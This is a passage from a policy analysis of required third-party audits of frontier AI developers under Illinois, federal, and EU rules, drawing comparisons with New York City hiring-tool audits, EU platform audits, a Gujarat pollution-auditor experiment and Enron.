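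The audit still has some value. A developer that left out one of the ten subjects would fail, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The company may loosen the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and rivals and journalists will presumably read it. But a developer that makes strict, specific promises is more likely to break one than a developer that makes vague ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise less.

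### Who may do the audit, and what they may see

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. No state body licenses or approves the auditor.

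The Illinois act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have standards of that name, but frontier AI has no equivalent. The act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance. One firm could spend three months re-running tests and another two weeks reading meeting minutes, and both could report that the developer had "substantially complied".

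The Illinois act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. For security, the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that checking a promised safeguard requires trying to break it, and the developer could reply that its test logs are enough. An auditor in Illinois might therefore see many more internal documents than one doing an AAL-1 audit on the Brundage scale, without ever prompting the model.

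### Who reads the full report

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus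 five years.

DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Officials who ask the developer for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. Yet the act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain some. The Attorney General could probably demand one in a lawsuit, but a lawsuit needs grounds, and the developer may have blacked out the passage that would supply them. In Bovens's account, accountability requires a forum that can question the actor, but here the developer decides how much of the evidence the state sees.

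The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is roughly the price of one AAL-2 audit. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements about risk and failing to follow the framework. Private citizens can't sue under the act, and it contains no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

### California and New York require disclosure

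California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification.

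Without an auditor, outsiders depend heavily on employees to tell them when a company ignores its published framework. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Illinois copied those protections. According to DLA Piper, New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, which leaves New York with the weakest check of the three states.

SB 53's supporters meant it to combine trust with verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with 13 contributors, explains that California lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify what they disclose. Ten months into the law's operation, the report concluded that the state still needed to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

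Ziosi writes that California will also have to decide how detailed a framework should be when it puts the law into effect. Developers will probably write one framework for all three states, so if California accepts a vague one, an Illinois auditor will have little to check.

### Two federal audits in one bill

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would audit the largest developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would take place twice a year. In return, the draft would block state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year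 preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted a version that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

The sponsors moved the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would create two kinds of audit. A "large" developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act, but the bill would also give the auditor access to staff and systems and have the Commerce Department set minimum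 requirements for frameworks.

A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it requires this judgment without writing detailed technical standards into law. In the example of the biology students, an IVO could tell the government that nine successes out of 20 is too many.

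Under the bill, the IVO would have to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model speeds up medical research but adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that would kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, and the research might well save more than that. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and an estimate ten times higher would be just as easy to defend. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

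### How the government would license and use IVOs

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored an adequate remedy.

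Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would ease the fear of liability that might otherwise push auditors towards yes-or-no questions about paperwork. It would also give IVOs one less reason to be careful, so their care would depend more on the threat of losing their licences.

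An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It would have to disclose any material limit on its access. Two other rules would partly cover the months between scheduled reviews. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to file another report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident.

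The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could read the IVO's full report and its supporting materials on request. The bill is inconsistent about the yearly compliance audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding to the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act doesn't itself oblige the developer to adopt them, but later regulations could. The bill's main power is for emergencies. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This would supply much of what Hill found missing from Amodei's embedded evaluators.

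The fines are also heavier than in Illinois. Breaking the audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that denied its IVO access for a month would risk about $30 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill could weaken over time because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the act.

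### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party audits or incident reports. This ban has no three-year limit. It appears to cover laws already in force despite the word "new", because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act as the kind of law the clause targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and set audit terms for the AI their governments buy.

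The change could delay audits as well as replace them. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would probably no longer be required, and the first federal compliance audits would be due by March 2028. The IVO assessments could take longer. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO once one with room for a client had been licensed. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days and then licensed such an IVO immediately, developers would have until about September 2028 to hire one.

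Illinois has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate audits. Its agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, and a developer that complies with that law then counts as complying with the state's.

As of early December 2026, neither federal proposal has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of the new Congress to want heavier regulation, but notes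 that any bill would need to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on companies to assess themselves. A vendor that sells a benefits-eligibility tool to a European city checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, even though the Act classes the tool as "high-risk". The main exception among stand-alone systems is high-risk biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have followed official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise they must use a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's usual checks, which often involve a notified body too.

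Under the act's own procedure, a notified body can examine the training and test data, and it can demand access to the trained model and its parameters if other evidence is insufficient. Few vendors will face such an examination, and none will soon, because amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU AI Act covers frontier models under separate rules for general-purpose AI. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but doesn't require an outsider to do it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They may skip the outside test if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found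 none. They also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any reports from the outside evaluators.

The code's evaluator tests the model, while the Illinois auditor checks the company. The evaluator might find that a safeguard fails without learning that managers ignored a warning about it, and the auditor might find the warning without testing the safeguard. Under both the code and the Illinois law, the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission has the stronger sanction. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that breaks the act's rules for general-purpose AI up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

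### The rules side by side

| Rule | Criteria | Auditor's access | Reader of the full report | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act, audits from 2028 | The act's section on frameworks, and the developer's own framework | Necessary materials, unredacted | Developer and auditor; the state gets a redacted copy | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | None | No audit report | $1 million; New York allows $3 million for repeat violations |
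| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Unclear, because two clauses conflict | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Commerce Department and US Attorney General, on request | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
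| EU AI Act, systems that need a notified body | The act's requirements for high-risk systems | Documents and data; the model itself if other evidence is insufficient | Notified body and provider; authorities on request | No certificate, so no lawful sale; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU code of practice, frontier models | Risk limits that the developer sets | The model, and information needed to test it | The AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the act |

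## What required audits have shown so far in hiring and on online platforms

The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so the best evidence on required audits comes from two older laws. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024. Both laws require a company to hire an outsider to check a complicated system and then to publish the result, though neither law is about catastrophic risk.

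### Which hiring tools New York covers

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to cover employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if it uses machine learning, statistics or something similar to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

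Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions, while the other gives the score 30% and the interview 70%. The law covers only the first firm, although the program could be equally biased at both.

An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test whether its results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be and doesn't require the employer to fix or abandon a biased tool. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and employers would then demand fairer software.

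### How the impact ratio works

The main number in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the tool passes to the next stage. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose the tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

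US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and the employer should justify the disparity. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. Groves and colleagues note in *Auditing Work* (2024) that a ratio above 0.8 doesn't fully protect an employer from a discrimination claim.

A good ratio is weak evidence of a good tool, because a program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would score close to 1.0 for every large group. A bad ratio can have different causes. The tool might mark down women's CVs, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience. To tell these apart, the auditor would need to know which applicants could do the job well, and the law doesn't require that information.

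The impact ratio can also be high when rejection rates differ greatly. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the women's impact ratio is about 0.92, above the four-fifths threshold. But the tool rejects 10% of the women and 2% of the men, so a woman is five times as likely to be turned away.

When there are few applicants, one person can change the impact ratio a lot. If three of ten women and four of ten men are selected, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.0. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense, but in the audits Wright and colleagues collected, it removed 20% of the impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. The law doesn't require any test for age or disability.

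The auditor's choice of data can also affect the ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets auditors exclude particular periods of past data if the report discloses it. A reader could see that a year was missing but couldn't work out what the ratio would have been with that year included.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

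Researchers found no posted audit for some 95% of these employers, but not all of them were necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use any such tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might also have paid for an audit and kept the result private, or posted the report where a trained student couldn't find it in half an hour. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance."

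The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may all have been right, but outsiders couldn't check, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight managers give the score. An employer whose managers approve nearly every recommendation could describe the score as one factor among several.

Employers' discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which might mean the tools are fair. But people in the audit business told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though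 it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

An employer has a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the fine. If employers mainly publish their good results, a rise in the average published ratio would not show that hiring tools had become fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

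### What the auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

Many of the auditors' problems involved data. The law applies to the employer, but the software vendor often holds the records an auditor needs. Some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements, and one auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get them. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex. The city's rules forbid auditors to infer these details, but interviewees said some did so from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is.

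An auditor also told the researchers that the city's guidance barely mentioned how to choose a sample. Someone acting in bad faith could easily have picked the rows of data that gave excellent results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, likewise list data reliability among the challenges that other cities should address. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that sells software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but would gain from more laws of this kind.

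The interviewees didn't agree on what made an auditor independent. Some also advised the clients they audited, and in a few early audits the auditor was another department of the employer. One auditor said the work had led clients' staff to discuss how their company used AI, a benefit that a count of published reports would not show.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

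The department looked at the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. It did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, which suggests that a careful reader could have found many of them in the public documents.

Closer reading would have helped only with employers that posted something. Applicants rejected by a tool usually don't know that the employer used it or how much weight its score had, so they have little reason to complain. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Interviews could test an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover it, provided the department also approaches employers that have posted nothing.

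The city passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders research into how such tools affect employees. The study may help future lawmakers, but it doesn't change which employers need an audit. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Unlike New York's audit law, which requires employers to measure a disparity, the Illinois rule makes them liable for discriminating.

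### How the EU audits online platforms

Companies have much less room to opt out of audits under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. Each must pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with all its main duties under the act, including handling reports of illegal content, labelling adverts, and assessing "systemic risks" to society such as disinformation.

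*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) sets out the rules for auditors of online platforms. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and may not take a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises, algorithms and test environments. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance accountants use.

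For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the text of Article 37 quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has one month to report how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe what it will do instead. New York employers have no comparable duty to respond to audits.

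### What the first two rounds found

KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of these audits, compared the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). In the table, the shares for all duties exclude any duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

| Result | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports analysed | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
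| All duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| All duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| All duties: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative on publishing accurate figures about content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Negative on telling users promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content | 15% | 43% |
| Negative on recommender systems | 13–25%, depending on the duty | 0% |

The results for individual duties are much more useful than the overall opinions, which look alarming but contain little information. If a platform has 80 duties and a 1% chance of failing each one independently, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. One failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so even an excellent platform would get a negative opinion more often than not.

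Some of those results show auditors catching errors. Zornetta reports that when Deloitte applied the fashion retailer Zalando's own methods to the company's internal data, it got different numbers from those Zalando had published. The travel site Booking.com had misreported how many government orders it received about illegal or unsafe products. LinkedIn had no proper inventory of the systems that produced its figures, so its auditor couldn't verify them. Readers could not have discovered these problems from the published figures alone. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* judged the audits more useful, on average, than the platforms' assessments of their own risks.

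It is harder to tell whether the platforms improved between the rounds. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative finding in 2024, but it had the highest share of them in 2025. Wikipedia itself may not have changed that much. Its 2025 auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times. The first audit, by the AI assurance firm Holistic AI, may also have been too generous. Zornetta notes that the firm found Wikipedia in compliance with a rule about report templates that had not yet come into force.

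Even counts of the same reports can differ. Zornetta's tally for 2024 lists no negative findings for YouTube, whereas KPMG says every platform except Wikipedia had at least one. Part of the difficulty is that the Commission's detailed rules for these audits don't define what counts as a material error or set benchmarks for compliance, so auditors had to develop their own criteria or rely on the platform's. Large audit firms had warned during the consultation that this would make reports harder to compare and could weaken auditors' independence.

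DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* shows that audit reports for eight platforms varied significantly in how they documented compliance with one simple duty, letting influencers mark their posts as advertising. This variation would have made it hard for a reader to tell which platform complied best.

### What auditors did with recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a user sees. Negative audit findings about them fell from several in 2024 to none in 2025, but the two articles involved require quite little. A platform must explain in plain language the main factors behind its recommendations, give users ways to change them, and offer at least one version that doesn't use a profile of the user. A platform could do all of this and still recommend videos about extreme dieting to teenagers.

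Even on these duties, auditors often found the explanations incomplete. KPMG reports that many platforms gave too little detail about how much weight each factor carried. If a video site lists "watch time" and "your interests" as factors without saying that watch time carries nine-tenths of the weight, its explanation is accurate but not very helpful.

Platforms have separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include the harms a recommender might cause. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found that auditors in the first round checked whether a platform had a documented process, linked each risk to a stated remedy, and had policies that broadly matched the law. Most opinions were positive or positive with comments, and only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative ones. For the dieting videos, an auditor making these checks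 could confirm that the platform had identified a risk to teenagers and adopted a filter. To find out whether the filter worked, the auditor would have to set up test accounts and watch what the system recommended.

DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticized limited testing, shallow checks of risk management, and a "surprising reluctance" to test recommender systems and form opinions on them. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, compared the auditors' approaches to recommenders and concluded that an audit's value depended on which firm did it and how that firm defined key terms. Both criticisms concern the first round of audits. In the second, auditors did test samples of recommenders' compliance, but mainly with duties about disclosure and user choice.

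### When the Commission was already investigating

Auditors sometimes declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission was investigating the same issue. In the first round, they did so four times on the systemic-risk duties. In the second, they reached no conclusion for 18% of platforms on the main duty to assess those risks, and for 14% on the general duty to protect children. They issued no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

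An auditor has some reason to be cautious during an investigation, since the regulator might soon publish a contrary decision. But withholding a conclusion leaves readers without an independent finding where the regulator has the most serious doubts. The critic at the DSA Observatory called these gaps "illegitimate". An auditor can still gather and report evidence during an investigation. Auditors also handled investigations inconsistently. In 2025, X's auditor made no negative finding on any individual duty but still issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

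X is also the clearest case of an auditor disagreeing with the regulator. In 2024 its auditor, FTI Consulting, reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave outside researchers the legally required access to public data. The Commission had preliminarily found the opposite. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the act, partly for failings in its public archive of adverts. The audits and the Commission's decision may not have covered the same period, so the fine alone doesn't prove that an auditor was wrong. But the audits' findings on each duty would have given readers little warning of it.

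By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, and 15 of these had led to investigations or formal proceedings. Besides the fine on X, two cases had ended in binding promises. TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users for spending time on its app, and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive personal data. These cases are evidence that the regulator can get results, but KPMG's figures don't show whether an audit prompted any of them.

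### Which failures would carry over to frontier developers

New York's biggest failure was in coverage, and that would probably matter least for frontier developers. Few companies are large enough for the Illinois act to cover, so people would notice if one of them published no audit. The EU has a known list of companies that must be audited, so KPMG could name the shopping site Temu and the adult site XNXX when they had published no report by December 2025. A New York employer that posted no audit on its website would have been one of hundreds.

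An auditor who relies on a developer's list of models could still miss a powerful one that only the company's researchers use. But a frontier developer holds its own test results and training records, so its auditor wouldn't have to get them from a reluctant vendor, as New York's auditors did.

Enforcement could easily fail in the same way for frontier audits in Illinois. The Comptroller rechecked the same companies' audits and found problems that the city had missed. Illinois officials may not be able to recheck audits this way, because they will receive only a redacted copy of each one. Someone with the full reports would need to recheck a sample, and the act doesn't give anyone that job.

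The weaknesses in the auditors' methods would carry over most directly to frontier AI audits. DSA auditors lacked agreed criteria, and frontier auditors in Illinois will too unless someone writes them before 2028. If a developer promises "appropriate safeguards" against biological misuse in its framework, its auditor will find that promise as hard to assess as DSA auditors found the adequacy of a platform's risk assessment. The easiest option for the auditor is to check that the documents exist and are consistent with each other.

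The DSA audits worked best where an auditor could count something, such as late replies to users or errors in a published table. Auditors of frontier AI developers could likewise count late incident reports and skipped tests. They would find it much harder to test a safeguard against an attack that has never happened, because there are no past failures to count. They would need to attack the safeguard themselves, and the Illinois act doesn't expressly give them the right to do so.

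## Whether an auditor paid by the company can be independent

New York employers and the EU's largest platforms choose and pay their own auditors, and from 2028 frontier developers will do the same under the Illinois act. Critics usually object to the fee, but a company can influence its auditor in several other ways.

Suppose an audit firm finds that a safeguard the developer promised to maintain against biological misuse fails one time in ten. The developer can hire a different firm next year, so the audit firm may lose a client if its report is harsh. If the firm also sells the developer consulting, or earns money by installing the developer's models for other businesses, it stands to lose much more than the audit fee. The developer also controls access and can show the next team fewer models. The contract may let the developer edit the report, which it could use to cut the figure of one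 in ten. The lead auditor may hope to work for the developer, which probably pays better. After three months in the same office as the people who built the safeguard, she may also not want to embarrass them.

A remedy for one of these threats may do nothing about the others. A non-profit evaluator that takes no fee has no income to lose, but it still needs the developer's permission for access, and its staff can still become friends with the developer's employees. The Illinois act bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still knows that a satisfied client is more likely to hire it again.

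### A trial with polluting factories

The best direct evidence on paid auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

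Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They changed the audit rules for a random half of 473 plants that were due for private audits. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

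Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges check plants in both groups. At plants under the old rules, the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, but auditors reported about 85%. So about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

Auditors under the old rules also tended to report readings just under the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, they put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one that passes without looking unusual.

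Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. So the new rules didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others, mostly because of cleaner water. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations,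 though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

### Which part of the package worked

The researchers can't say how much each reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. The reforms probably depended on each other. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor will get more work. If someone else assigns the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the cost, the auditor has to skip measurements. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

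The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell through the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a college had recently checked one of the firms' clients. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so repeat checks may help even where a government can't change who pays.

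Suppose an AI audit firm expects $1 million in future profit from a developer, and an honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. Honesty would then cost the firm $300,000 in expected profit. Now suppose an outside body rechecks 20% of reports and bars any firm it catches in a false one, which would cost the firm $3 million. If the rechecks catch every false report they examine, a false report has an expected cost of $600,000, and the firm does better by being honest. If they catch only a third of the false reports they examine, the expected cost drops to $200,000, and the firm does better by $100,000 if it lies.

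How far the Gujarat result applies to AI therefore depends largely on how well an AI audit can be rechecked. An engineer can go back to a chimney and measure its dust again, and a second tester can repeat an attack on a safeguard and count how often it succeeds. But some of the most important findings about frontier models aren't measurements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, noted that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that its best model couldn't easily do the job of a junior researcher. A second auditor could survey the same 16 people but would have no comparable measurement to check their answers against.

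Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Frontier AI has few evaluators and, in most places, no such regulator. But Gujarat's audits were very poor before the reforms. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed beforehand that the audits were unreliable. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, so the same reforms might have less to correct in AI.

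### Enron's auditor and the rating agencies

People who distrust paid auditors often cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, and former Andersen staff held senior finance jobs at Enron. Those fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm, so Andersen as a whole lost far more than it gained from Enron. A better explanation than the firm selling its judgement for fees may be that the partners in Houston, whose careers depended on Enron, carried little of the risk to everyone else.

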